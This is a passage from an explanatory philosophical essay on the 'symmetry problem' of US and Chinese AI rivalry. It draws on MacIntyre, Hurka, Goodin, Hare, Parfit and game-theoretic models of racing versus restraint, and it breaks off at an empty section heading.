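# The symmetry problem when rival nations each claim permission to favor themselves in AI

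## What the symmetry problem is

The symmetry problem is a puzzle about the ethics of national rivalry in artificial intelligence (AI). Most people think it is acceptable for citizens and governments to care more about their own country than about others. Suppose they are right, and that Americans are therefore permitted to try to make the United States dominant in AI. Chinese citizens then seem to be permitted to do the same for China. But if both countries try, each may rush a dangerous technology out of fear of the other, and each may achieve less of what it wanted for itself than if both had held back. People who work on the question disagree about whether that would happen and whether, if it did, the permission was flawed from the start.

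### The principle in American policy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* is unusually frank about the idea that gives rise to the symmetry problem. The document is dated November 2025, and the administration released it on December 4, according to the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research group in Washington. Under the heading "Primacy of Nations", the White House calls it "natural and just that all nations put their interests first", and says the United States will put its own interests first and encourage other nations to do the same.

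Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House lists what Americans should want from such a world, including that US technology and standards "drive the world forward". It lists AI first among the fields where this should happen, before biotech and quantum computing. In the section on Asia, it includes AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power, and calls for research to preserve and advance the American advantage in them. The White House rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, but in the same sentence commits to preventing others from dominating globally and, in some cases, regionally.

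All this can be read as a consistent policy of leading without dominating and keeping anyone else from dominating, but Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center doubts that reading. Grieco counts up the superlatives (the most powerful military, the strongest economy, the most advanced science) and concludes that the administration is still pursuing primacy, only by other means. The superlatives matter here because every nation may put its own interests first, but only one can have the world's most advanced technology. A Chinese official who applied the White House's principle to China would want Chinese technology and standards to drive the world forward, and would try to keep the United States from becoming dominant enough to threaten China. Another Stimson contributor described the Chinese reaction to the strategy as "overwhelmingly positive", largely because of its turn toward a balance of power.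 The principle's appeal to a rival is some evidence that it is more than a slogan, but no evidence that the two countries' aims are compatible.

The White House adds a further claim, that "the world works best when nations prioritize their interests." This is a prediction about results, separate from the claim about justice, and AI may be a case where it fails. The worry runs in four steps:

1. We Americans may favor our own country, and that includes trying to lead in AI.
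2. Being American is not special in this respect, so Chinese citizens may favor theirs in the same way.
3. Both countries use the permission, and both race.
4. When both race, both lose: each gets less of what it wanted than if neither had raced.

Racing here means sacrificing some safety to speed up one's AI development and get ahead of a rival. Restraint means pausing or keeping to a slower, safer pace.

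These steps need different kinds of support. Getting from "we may" to "so may they" takes moral reasoning. The claim that both nations will then race is a prediction about governments, and it isn't obviously true, because a government doesn't have to use a permission and can want a lead without cutting corners to get it. Whether both lose depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead in it is worth.

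In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1984) described a similar slide from shared loyalty into conflict. On his account, patriotism requires me to show "peculiar devotion to my nation and you to yours". When two communities need the same land or fuel to survive, each patriot strives for their own side, to the point of war if necessary. MacIntyre wanted to show how much patriotism can conflict with impartial morality. In his example, however, the resource is fixed, so whatever one community gets, the other goes without. The AI case is more puzzling because both sides can lose while each acts on its own loyalty.

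### What sort of permission it is

Partiality means giving more weight to the interests of one's own people than to the equal interests of others. Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality* (1997), describes a nationalist as someone who cares more about his or her own nation and its people than about other nations and their people. This description doesn't specify how much more, so someone can be partial to Americans and still give Chinese lives a great deal of weight.

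A permission to be partial is weaker than a duty. If Americans are permitted but not required to favor their country, an American can work for either a joint slowdown with China or an American lead without doing wrong. Nationalists often claim a duty as well. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan takes the defining claim of nationalism to be that members of a nation generally may, and often must, give one another's interests some priority over those of foreigners. The duty needs further argument because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) points out, showing that a moderate patriotism is unobjectionable does not show that anyone has a duty to be a patriot. The difference matters for the four steps because a duty to seek the lead would put both nations under moral pressure to race, while a permission would leave both free to stop.

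A permission is also weaker than a right to succeed. Two bakers on one street may each try to win the other's customers, and neither wrongs the other by succeeding. In the same way, an American can consistently accept that China is permitted to seek the lead in AI while trying to keep China from getting it. The White House takes a position of this kind, holding that other nations should put their own interests first and that the United States will stop them from becoming too dominant. Both sides can therefore have permission to seek the lead even though both cannot win it, which answers the objection that such a permission is incoherent.

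What partiality gives people is an agent-relative aim, an aim that differs from one agent to another, such as "that my country does well". Derek Parfit introduced the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes Parfit on moral theories that give "to different agents, different aims", and sets out a test that Thomas Nagel devised for the reasons behind such aims. Write the reason as a general principle, and see whether the principle still has to mention the person who has the reason. Here are two principles that an American might hold:

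- For every person *p*: if an act will benefit *p*'s country, *p* has a reason to do it.
- For every person *p*: if an act will benefit the United States, *p* has a reason to do it.

The principle about *p*'s country is agent-relative. It treats an engineer in California and an engineer in Shanghai exactly alike, but gives them opposing aims because their countries differ. The principle about the United States gives both engineers the same aim of favoring the United States.

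People who argue for American dominance in AI often shift from favoring their own country to claiming that America should win because it stands for freedom. MacIntyre distinguishes this attitude from patriotism, because if a country deserves support for championing an ideal, people of every nationality have reason to support it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly distinguishes the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that the nation morally should race because its victory would be much better for the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field.) The second claim may be true, and it would break the symmetry if it were, but anyone who relies on it is no longer claiming permission to favor their own country.

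### From "we may" to "so may they"

Extending the permission to the rival depends on universalizability. A moral judgment is universalizable if its holder is prepared to apply it to everyone in a relevantly similar position. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), the Oxford philosopher who did most to develop the idea, thought universalizability was part of the logic of moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the mere fact that two people are different individuals never counts as a relevant difference.

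Hare's own illustration, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B simply decides to have A imprisoned, there may be no argument against him. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he accepts a principle that holds for any creditor in that position, including C. B must then agree that C ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to do.

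Saying that a country "may" favor itself commits the speaker to less than saying that it "ought" to. An American who says "we may favor our own country" need not want China to race, let alone help it, but gives up the right to condemn Chinese citizens merely for favoring theirs. Hare eventually concluded that anyone who reasons morally must weigh everybody's preferences equally, which would make national partiality hard to justify. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on that much stronger conclusion. It requires only that a moral judgment stay the same when the countries' names are swapped.

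The rule leaves room for real differences. Hare insisted that a principle can be very specific and still universal, so long as it names no individual. "Democracies may seek to lead in AI" is therefore universal, but "The United States may seek to lead in AI" is not, because it names a particular country. But people find differences easily. In a 1966 lecture in New Zealand, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Ideas Endangering Peace*, Hare remarked that people could sustain nationalism by treating differences among nations, often trivial ones, as relevant. He was criticizing an extreme case, someone who pursues his country's interests in complete disregard of everyone else's, but milder partiality can go wrong in the same way.

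If universal principles may not contain names, it is unclear how they apply to a person who loves Canada, by name, for its own history. In *Patriotism & Moral Theology*, Hare's son, John Hare (2020), concludes that the requirement needs loosening, because someone may properly love a country for features that no other country could have. This does not seem to damage the symmetry, because the younger Hare allows people in general some preference for those to whom they have ties of kinship, friendship or citizenship, and "one's own country" is not a name.

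### Nationalists who refuse the step

Some nationalists, whom McMahan calls radical particularists, claim permission to favor their own nation but deny it to others. In its blunt form, their view is that we may give priority, perhaps absolute priority, to our own people, while other peoples have no such justification. "Their duty is to submit to us," McMahan writes on the particularist's behalf. McMahan's entire reply is that this view "is not worth discussing."

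That is brusque, but one can supply a reason. Suppose an American says that only Americans may favor their own, and cites no further fact about Americans. A Chinese listener can say the same about the Chinese, and neither will have given any reason to think they are right. If the American instead cited an elected government, for example, or a better record on safety, the claim would apply to any nation with that feature, and outsiders could check whether the United States has it and whether it matters.

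McMahan also describes a more theoretical particularist, who thinks each community has its own morality, with authority only over its own members. He finds this view somewhat more tenable but sets it aside too. An American who held it could neither condemn nor approve of a Chinese push for AI dominance. If the American and Chinese pushes together made both countries worse off, they would still do so under this view.

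Universalist nationalists, by contrast, hold that members of every nation, with perhaps a few exceptions, may favor their own. Most of them are also warmly attached to their own nation. The White House's sentence about "all nations" puts it in this camp, at least officially. Marcia Baron's defense of liberal patriotism is also universalist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her view, it is good, on certain matters and within limits, for an American to put American interests first, and the same is true of a Cuban and Cuban interests. Everyday political talk is less even-handed. The same encyclopedia entry describes a familiar double standard that calls "us" patriots and "them" nationalists. People who use it can get most of the benefits of particularism without defending it openly.

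Universalist nationalism is fair in one sense, because the principle that everyone may favor their own nation is not biased toward any nation. McMahan calls this formal impartiality. He warns that it does little to support the nationalist's case, because the serious challenge concerns whether people must also be impartial in how they act. An unbiased rule can also be dangerous, as a rule that everybody may drive as fast as they like would be.

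### Two games

Game theory offers a precise way to say what "both lose" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the race as a choice that two players make, each deciding whether to race or to hold back. With the United States and China as the players, their numbers look like this:

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
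| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Each number gives an outcome's rank by how well it serves that country's own aims. Racing alone ranks highest because the country that races might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all others. Restraint alone ranks lowest because the rival might gain that advantage. Mutual racing ranks below mutual restraint because both countries give up safety and neither gets an uncontested chance at the advantage.

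If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

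Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters. They use the table to illustrate the view they are attacking, and they change the payoffs later in the paper.

The game changes if each country, on reflection, prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, perhaps because an unsafe system could ruin the country that built it. The 4s and 3s in the table then swap places. If China holds back, the United States now does best by holding back too. If China races, the United States still does best by racing, since 2 is still more than 0. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable once the two countries reach it, but so is mutual racing, and a country that merely fears the other will race has a reason to race first. How confident a country would need to be in its rival's restraint depends on the size of the gaps between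 outcomes as well as their order. If the swapped numbers were real quantities, restraint would be the better bet only for a country that put the chance of its rival's restraint above two in three.

Either game can leave two countries racing when both would prefer that neither did, but the remedies differ. In an assurance game, good information might be enough, because each side has a reason to hold back if inspectors can show it that the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information gives each side a reason to race, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement, will help.

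Two separate questions remain. The first is whether a permission that both nations hold actually leads them into a trap, which depends on the true payoffs, how strongly each side prefers itself, and what the two governments are doing. The second is whether such a trap would cancel the permission. Parfit argued that a moral theory is in trouble when everyone who follows it does worse by that theory's own standards. But two bakers who ruin each other in a price war both lose, and it is not obvious that either did anything wrong.

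## The view that both nations may favor themselves

Someone who thinks the permission is shared will say that neither baker did anything wrong, and that the same goes for the United States and China. In his Brookings Institution essay *In defense of a reasonable patriotism* (2018), William Galston sees no contradiction in principle between universal standards of right and attachment to one country. He says universality concerns the range of cases a principle covers, and "it has nothing to do with the scope of our primary allegiance."

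That answers one worry, but it doesn't explain why anyone may favor their own country. If the reasons applied only to Americans, or only to countries that are already ahead, the rival nations wouldn't both have the permission.

### Grounds that any nation can claim

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin asked what magic there was in the word "my". Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, retells the case behind the question: a house is on fire, and you have time to save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin would have saved the benefactor. Few people agree with him, but his question is fair. Answering "because she's mine" only repeats the word he asked about, so a defender of partiality has to give a further reason.

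McMahan argues that simply caring more about certain people can't be enough to justify favoring them, because racists could then defend their own partiality in the same way. The reasons have to come from relations between people, which McMahan regards as objective features of the world that anyone can recognize, including people who don't stand in them. If this is right, an American can see that the same relations hold among Chinese people, so the justification applies equally to both nations.

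In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka asks whether favoring one's nation is more like favoring one's family, which most people accept, or more like favoring one's race, which most people condemn. He answers that people who have done good together, or suffered together, have a reason to care specially about one another. A husband and wife who have nursed each other through illnesses share this kind of history, and so, to a lesser degree, do the members of a nation who have built up its schools, hospitals and laws. The tie among millions of strangers is looser than the tie within a family, so it supports a weaker partiality. On Hurka's account, the Chinese have as good a claim to this partiality as Americans or anyone else, because they have lived through invasion and famine together and have built a modern economy together.

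David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), defends an ethics that gives weight to special relationships, partly because people pursue justice more readily when their duties connect with their sense of who they are. Miller thinks this is consistent with universal values such as human rights. In his view, a group can give rise to special duties if it is valuable in itself, it is not inherently unjust, and the duties are an integral part of the relationships within it. Friendship is the easiest example, because a person who feels no special concern for a friend has stopped treating them as a friend.

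It is less clear that nationality works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone can save only one of two strangers in mortal danger, one of whom is a compatriot. The entry concludes that there is no duty to save the compatriot, and many readers will agree. But this is an objection to a *duty* of partiality, and the symmetry problem requires only a permission.

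Miller's condition about injustice is a bigger difficulty for the claim that these grounds apply to every nation. Andrew Mason, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, bases special obligations on the value of citizenship, by which he means equal standing and a chance to help shape the laws. A critic of the Chinese government could say that it gives its citizens little of either, so Mason's ground is weaker there. The reply is that Hurka's ground, at least, belongs to a people, whatever one thinks of its rulers. MacIntyre similarly says that patriots are loyal to "the nation conceived as a project" and may oppose the government of the day, as Adam von Trott did when he joined the plot against Hitler. An American who dislikes the Chinese Communist Party can therefore still accept that Chinese citizens may favor one another. Whether they may do so by helping that government build powerful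 AI is a separate question, which depends on facts about the government.

Goodin, by contrast, supposes that at bottom there are no special duties, only general ones that everybody owes to everybody. If hundreds of people rush in to help a swimmer in trouble off a crowded beach, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, a hospital patient does better with one doctor than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks national boundaries assign responsibility in the same way. They make American officials responsible for Americans and Chinese officials responsible for the Chinese, and everyone is better off than if all governments tried to look after everybody at once.

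This ground extends to other nations more directly than the other two, because the arrangement would be pointless if only one nation had it. Goodin openly accepts that if special duties get all their force from general ones, "our fellow countrymen" turn out to be "not so very special after all", and more general considerations can sometimes override what we owe them. According to the encyclopedia, patriots will find this an alien account of what they feel. They don't think of their country as a responsibility assigned to them for the sake of efficiency.

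The arrangement is also open to revision. An incompetent lifeguard should lose the job. Goodin adds that people should settle such matters at another level and in another forum, and that meanwhile it is nearly always best to let the appointed lifeguard carry out the rescue. In the AI case, this suggests that American officials should keep looking after Americans while others, or the same officials at another time, ask whether separate national governments should be in charge of such a technology. A follower of Hurka or Miller has less reason to ask this, because people still share a past even when the results are bad.

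### Judging a rival by one's own standard

During the First World War, MacIntyre recalls, the sociologist Max Weber held that Germany deserved support because its cause was that of *Kultur*, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim held just as firmly that France deserved support because its cause was that of civilization. Each treated his nation's interest as universal, which left the other side with no legitimate interest to defend.

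In *Politics Among Nations*, Hans Morgenthau (1978), a leading figure in political realism, which explains what states do by their pursuit of power, treated this habit as both a moral and a political mistake. He wrote that nearly all nations are tempted to present their own aims as the moral purposes of the universe, and that the result can be a "crusading frenzy" that destroys nations. His remedy was to regard every nation, including one's own, as pursuing its interests, which he defined in terms of power. People who do this can "judge other nations as we judge our own". He expected this moderation in judgment to lead to moderate policies that protect their own country's interests while respecting those of others.

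One of Morgenthau's examples was China. After the Communists took power in 1949, Western governments had to decide whether the new government's conduct met Western moral standards, and also whether to deal with it. Morgenthau thought the conduct plainly did not meet those standards, but that whether to deal with the government depended on each side's interests and power. He objected to people who let the moral judgment settle the second question. An American who followed him today could condemn much of what Beijing does and still regard its pursuit of AI as the ordinary behavior of a large state. That American would find it easier to bargain with China than someone who saw the Chinese program as a crime in itself.

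Morgenthau's argument removes a common reason for denying the rival's permission, the belief that only our side has a cause. It does less to establish a shared permission, since the fact that all states pursue power doesn't show that any of them may do so. Morgenthau is also hard to cite in defense of racing, because he called prudence, the weighing of consequences, the supreme virtue in politics. He harshly criticized Neville Chamberlain, whose motives he thought good but whose policies helped bring on a world war. He would be no more sympathetic to a leader who raced into a disaster out of love of country.

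### Whether the two permissions contradict each other

Philosophers have argued over a closely related puzzle about individuals. Ethical egoism is the view that everyone ought to pursue their own interests. In *Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism* (1957), the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued that anyone who puts this forward as a principle for everybody is inconsistent. He assumed that holding such a principle means wanting people to act on it. On that assumption, an egoist who says that everyone should look out for themselves wants to come out on top, but also wants Tom, Dick and Harry each to come out on top. These wants can't all be satisfied, and they don't form a coherent attitude.

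Jesse Kalin replied in *In Defense of Egoism* (1970) with an example from chess. Suppose I notice that my opponent can put my king in check by moving a bishop. I can see that my opponent ought to make this move, but it doesn't follow that I want them to make it or that I should point it out. I may sit quietly and hope they miss it. Medlin had confused believing that someone ought to do something with wanting them to do it, and players in competitive games regularly believe their opponent ought to make a move without wanting them to make it.

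A critic can object that "ought" in chess is only advice about how to win, so the example proves little about morality. This objection has some force against the egoist but much less against a national permission, because a permission involves no "ought", and an American who grants it can still hope that China fails. Goodin notes in passing that there could be a "rule of universal partiality", and his example, that everyone ought to take care of their own children, sounds like common sense. Few people would say that two parents contradict themselves when each hopes their own child will get the last place at a school.

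Kalin's egoist has a reason to keep quiet, since urging other people to be selfish tends to make them better rivals. The White House has instead publicly encouraged every nation to put itself first. That isn't inconsistent, though it may be unwise if the aim is to stay ahead.

So Medlin's charge fails against the shared permission. But this success is limited because chess is a friendly example. Two people sit down to play under rules they both know, and the loser goes home unharmed.

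### What makes rivalry acceptable in games, markets and courts

People who defend national rivalry often compare it to sport or business, where we let people try to beat each other and think no worse of them. The comparison works only if AI competition shares whatever makes those contests acceptable.

The best-known answer for markets comes from the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). A firm may try to take its rival's customers, although treating a neighbor that way would ordinarily be unkind, because price competition tends to get people the goods they want at low cost. This benefit to everyone else excuses the firm's single-mindedness. But a company that makes money by polluting a river or hiding a defect from buyers is profiting from a breakdown in the mechanism that was supposed to justify its conduct, so Heath concludes that it shouldn't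 do so, even where the law allows it.

Arthur Applbaum is more suspicious of this line of argument. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), he examined lawyers, officials and business people who say that their role allows them to deceive or harm others. He argued that institutions can't ordinarily make it morally permissible to do what would be wrong without them. A lawyer who misleads a jury still misleads it if he calls this zealous advocacy, and the name doesn't justify the act to anyone it harms. The same would be true of a government that sabotaged a foreign data center and called it "strategic competition".

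Goodin also compares states to lawyers in court. An accused person does better with a lawyer who argues only that person's side, but a system in which all lawyers plead for their own clients serves justice only if everyone has a lawyer. He thinks that among states, too, what he calls "universal special pleading" fulfills our duties to everyone only if everyone has a protector who is willing and able to do the job.

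These arguments suggest that we accept rivalry when somebody enforces rules against cheating, losing is bearable, bystanders aren't harmed, and people other than the winner benefit. AI competition between the United States and China partly meets some of these conditions.

The view that both nations may favor themselves is strongest when applied to the benefits of AI. Companies in the two countries push each other to make AI systems better and cheaper, and a hospital in Kenya or a factory in Brazil can gain from the result whichever side is ahead. This part of the competition is a market, and Heath's defense of markets applies to much of it.

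Enforcement is much weaker, because each government can police companies on its own territory but no one has authority over both governments. Bystanders also have reason to worry, since a serious accident with a powerful system could harm people outside the country that built it. Most countries build no frontier systems. Their governments can speak for their people but, without chips or laboratories, can do little to protect them in this contest. Goodin compares states to bathers who would like to swim without having to watch out for everyone else. They may do so only after making sure there is a lifeguard. If he is right, two countries that want to press their own citizens' claims in AI owe the rest of the world some arrangement that protects it.

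The comparison with sport and business fits the commercial contest over AI fairly well, but it fits the contest for supremacy badly because losing could be permanent. A bankrupt baker can open another shop, and a beaten team plays again next season. A country that fell behind in sales of AI services could also recover, but one whose rival had gained a decisive strategic advantage might have no chance to try again.

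Defenders of the shared permission can reasonably answer much of this. Applbaum's doubt concerns acts that would be wrong if no institution excused them, and training engineers, building power stations and designing a better model are not such acts. A Chinese laboratory that releases a better system than its American competitors disappoints them but doesn't wrong them, and this would be true even without any rules of competition. On this reply, the permission rests on shared history, valuable relationships or assigned responsibility, and the comparison with games serves only to show that rivals can both be in the right. The lack of a referee matters for theft, sabotage and endangering other people, but not for the large part of national effort that involves none of these.

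The answer works least well for someone who relies on Goodin, because he bases the permission to favor one's own nation on the good of the whole system. Evidence that the system serves people badly therefore counts directly against that permission.

### Benefiting, leading and dominating

So far, "favoring one's own country" has covered several different aims. A government might want AI to make its people healthier and richer. It might want its country to be ahead of every other country in AI, or so far ahead that it can dictate to the others. Politicians easily move from one aim to another in speeches, but the aims differ in how far two countries can both achieve them at once.

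| Aim | What success would mean for the United States | Could China achieve the same aim at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting | AI makes Americans healthier, safer or richer | Yes |
| Leading | American AI is ahead of Chinese AI | Not in the same field |
| Dominating | The United States can impose its terms on China | No, and China could pursue its other aims only as far as the United States allowed |

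The case for letting both nations favor themselves is strongest when the aim is to benefit their own people. A medical system that helps doctors in Ohio takes nothing away from patients in Sichuan, and may well help them too once the methods spread. All three grounds for partiality directly support this aim, because they all concern care for particular people.

Leading is a fairly mild competitive aim. The lead can change hands, and different countries can hold it in different fields, such as language models and robotics. The country in second place may still be doing very well by its own past standards. The grounds for partiality support leading mostly as a means to other benefits. If being ahead brings Americans good jobs or keeps them safe, anyone permitted to seek those benefits for them may also seek the lead. Shared history and assigned responsibility give little support for seeking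 it only for the pleasure of being ahead.

Tolstoy thought patriotism was stupid because every patriot believes their own country is the best, and only one can be. The encyclopedia replies that a patriot needn't believe this. People can love their country for its merits and want it to flourish without ranking it above all others or wanting it to come first. George Orwell used this difference to distinguish patriots from nationalists. A patriot, in his sense, is devoted to a place and a way of life and has no wish to force them on anyone, while a nationalist wants as much power and prestige for the nation as possible. In Orwell's terms, the permission to benefit one's people is patriotic, while the goal of dominance is nationalist.

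Every nation could seek dominance without contradiction, just as several candidates may run for the same office. But the winner of an election gets limited powers for a limited time, and the losers can run again. A dominant country would face neither limit unless it chose to.

Under Baron's liberal patriotism, as Pauline Kleingeld explains it in *Kantian Patriotism* (2000), partiality toward one's country is justified if, and to the extent that, similar partiality would be permissible for anyone in similar circumstances. This condition also limits how much partiality anyone may claim. An American who claims permission to seek dominance must accept that China does no wrong in trying to gain the power to dictate to Americans. A few hard-headed realists might sincerely accept this, but most people who talk about American dominance would not. Those who would not should stop claiming that permission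 for themselves.

Goodin's account gives a more direct reason against seeking dominance. He thinks states may favor their own citizens because every people has a state that can protect it. A dominant country would take that protection away from everyone else, since other governments could protect their citizens only as far as the dominant one allowed. So a government that used its assigned responsibility to justify seeking dominance would be trying to destroy the arrangement that gave it that responsibility. Hurka's and Miller's grounds don't rule out dominance in this way, but they don't offer much support for it either. Caring about one's compatriots is a reason to want them safe and prosperous, which they can be without their country controlling any other. The exception is when dominating is the only way to avoid being dominated, and that depends on what the rival is doing.

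### Fighting over what only one side can have

MacIntyre would say that this view makes partiality seem too easy to reconcile with impartial morality. In a conflict over land or fuel, he thought, patriotism can require each community to fight, sometimes perhaps even when only large interests are at stake, whereas impersonal morality requires them to divide the resource so that each person counts equally. He saw the same clash in conflicts over how to live. Rome and the British Empire needed secure frontiers, but the Scottish Gaels, the Iroquois and the Bedouin regarded raiding across such frontiers as part of a good life. No neutral arbiter could have satisfied both sides. If patriotism always gave way to impartial morality in such cases, its critics would regard it as "a set of practically empty slogans".

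This position rests on the view that people learn moral rules from a particular community, in the form that community gives them, and need its support to live up to them. On this view, a person who abandons the community for the sake of morality risks losing both.

Stephen Nathanson answered this argument in *In Defense of "Moderate Patriotism"* (1989). He pointed out that even if people do learn morality from a community, that community could be a family, a town or a religion rather than a nation, and the argument would then make loyalty to it the central virtue. Partiality can also have limits and still be real. The Ten Commandments are mostly rules for how to treat anyone at all, but they also tell people to honor their own father and mother, and few readers see a conflict between the two. Nathanson's moderate patriot cares specially about one country, but fights for it only in a just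 war, sometimes puts humanity in general first, and makes support for the country depend on how it behaves.

MacIntyre conceded that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger", because it places some of a nation's projects beyond criticism. But he thought impartial morality was dangerous too, because every country needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first checking whether an impartial judge would approve of the cause, and a nation of only impartial people might not find enough of them. Nathanson's patriot, who will fight but wants to know what for, falls between those soldiers and the impartial people. Whether an army could rely on such patriots is partly a question about psychology, which neither philosopher settles.

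Much depends on whether what is at stake in AI resembles MacIntyre's scarce land, and in most respects it doesn't. Two countries can use the same method for training AI systems. Chips and electricity are scarcer, but both countries can make more of them. A moderate patriot at an American laboratory could therefore work long hours to put the United States ahead, accept that a counterpart in Beijing was doing the same for China, and expect both countries to benefit. But the two countries can't share dominance. If Americans and Chinese came to believe that the country in second place would not survive as an independent nation, they would face the kind of choice MacIntyre described, and moderate patriotism would be hardest to maintain when the limits it sets mattered most.

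## The view that shared failure defeats the permission

A rule can be consistent and fair to every nation and still turn out badly for everyone who follows it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) thought that a morality that turns out badly in one particular way must contain a mistake. He raised the question in *Is Common-Sense Morality Self-Defeating?* (1979) and treated it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he challenged the ordinary belief that we owe more to our children, friends, clients and fellow citizens than to strangers.

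### How a morality can defeat itself

Parfit thinks of a moral theory as giving each person certain aims. People successfully follow the theory when they do whichever available act best achieves their aims. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, this is certain to leave each person's aims worse achieved than if nobody in the group had done so.

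The definition is narrow. Self-defeat is direct when the acts the theory recommends cause the damage. Parfit regards it as less serious when the damage comes from people trying and failing, or from the kind of character the theory encourages. Self-defeat is collective when each person has done the best they could for their own aims, given what everybody else did. Everyone in the group must also lose, each by their own measure. A morality that makes most people worse off and a few better off isn't self-defeating in this sense, though it may be a bad morality.

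Parfit's main example has two parents who can't communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Suppose each child is about to catch one illness that means a week in the hospital and another that means two weeks. Each parent has time to prevent either their own child's one-week illness or the other child's two-week illness. Here are the results, next to the payoffs from the two-player AI race described earlier. Fewer weeks and higher payoffs are better.

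| Who puts their own first | Weeks in hospital: child A, child B | Payoffs: United States, China |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents (both countries race) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A's parent (only the United States races) | 0, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Only B's parent (only China races) | 3, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Neither parent (both countries hold back) | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Looking after your own child saves that child a week in the hospital, whatever the other parent does. Ordinary morality therefore seems to require both parents to look after their own children. But when both do, each child spends two weeks in the hospital when they could have spent one.

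The national payoffs have the same pattern if each government aims for its own country to do well. But a parent who gives up priority actively helps the other child, while a country that holds back only refrains from something, so Parfit's poor fishermen are closer to the AI case. Each can feed his own children slightly better by fishing without limit, whatever the other fishermen do. But when they all fish without limit, the stock declines and everybody's children go hungry.

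Parfit himself extended the point to governments. If two lawyers in a prisoner's dilemma each fight only for their own client, both clients get longer sentences. In the same way, he thought, all citizens can lose when every government gives priority to its own. The problem arises whether people give priority to themselves or to somebody else, so a government can't escape it by pointing out that it races for its people's sake rather than its own.

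He was more cautious about the arms race of his own day. In a true case of self-defeat, neither side's choice affects the other's. He thought this might hold for secret weapons research by the United States and the Soviet Union, but doubted that it held for building and deploying weapons, because each side could see what the other was doing and both faced the same decision repeatedly. He also doubted that progress in research alone would let either country dictate to the other. Whether AI fits the pattern any better is a factual question, and if it doesn't, the argument has no force against racing.

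### Why common aims escape

The trouble arises only when people have different aims. Suppose both governments wanted Americans and Chinese alike to do well, and suppose the payoffs were real quantities that could be added. Mutual restraint would total 6, and every other outcome 4. A government with this aim would hold back if it expected its rival to hold back. More generally, when people jointly bring about the best outcome by a shared standard, each must have done the best thing available by that standard, so they never have to abandon a shared aim to achieve it.

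A shared aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome, though. If China races, the total is 4 whatever the United States does, so an American government that also raced would still be following the shared aim. Both countries could end up with 2 each without either making a mistake. Parfit calls a theory like this indeterminate. Its followers may miss the best outcome, but they can reach it without disobeying the theory, and he considers this a lesser fault than self-defeat.

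Parfit admitted that his argument doesn't establish that everyone should exchange their separate aims for common ones, though he found that conclusion simple and appealing. If everybody stopped favoring their own people in every situation, most would gain but some would lose, and those who lost could not say that their old morality had failed by its own standards.

### The three revisions

Parfit therefore changes ordinary morality only where it defeats itself. He abbreviates it as M, and calls the people to whom someone owes special concern that person's M-related people. His revisions, slightly shortened, are these:

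- R1: When M is self-defeating, "we should all ideally do what will cause" everyone's M-given aims to be better achieved.
- R2: When a shared benefit depends on contributions, each person ought to contribute "if he believes that there will be at least *k* contributors".
- R3: When M is self-defeating, each person "ought to give no priority" to his M-related people, if he believes that at least *k* others will do likewise.

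R1 describes what people should do if everyone tries and everyone succeeds. R2 and R3 apply when some people won't cooperate. *k* is the size of the smallest group whose members do better if they all hold back than if nobody does. In a village with a hundred boats, *k* might be forty. With two countries it is two, because a country that holds back alone gets 0, but gets 2 if both race.

Read literally, R3 would then require two *other* countries to hold back, when there is only one. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, restates the rule so that the person deciding counts toward *k*. Under the restated rule, the United States and China each ought to hold back if it believes the other will.

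This would still be a sacrifice. If China is going to hold back, the United States could get 4 by racing, but under R3 it must settle for 3. Parfit insists on the same point about the fishermen. Once enough of them have limited their catch, each could feed his own children better by cheating. Love for his children therefore won't make him keep to the limit, which is why Parfit thinks morality has to require restraint.

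Parfit allows an exception for love. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. Parfit accepts that loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children in this way, even if fewer children survive in such cases. He does not extend this exception to governments, which he thinks ought to be *able* to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens. Even if national loyalty is a kind of love, as a reader of Hurka or Miller may argue, defense officials can sign a treaty and still love their country.

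### Why failure would count against a morality

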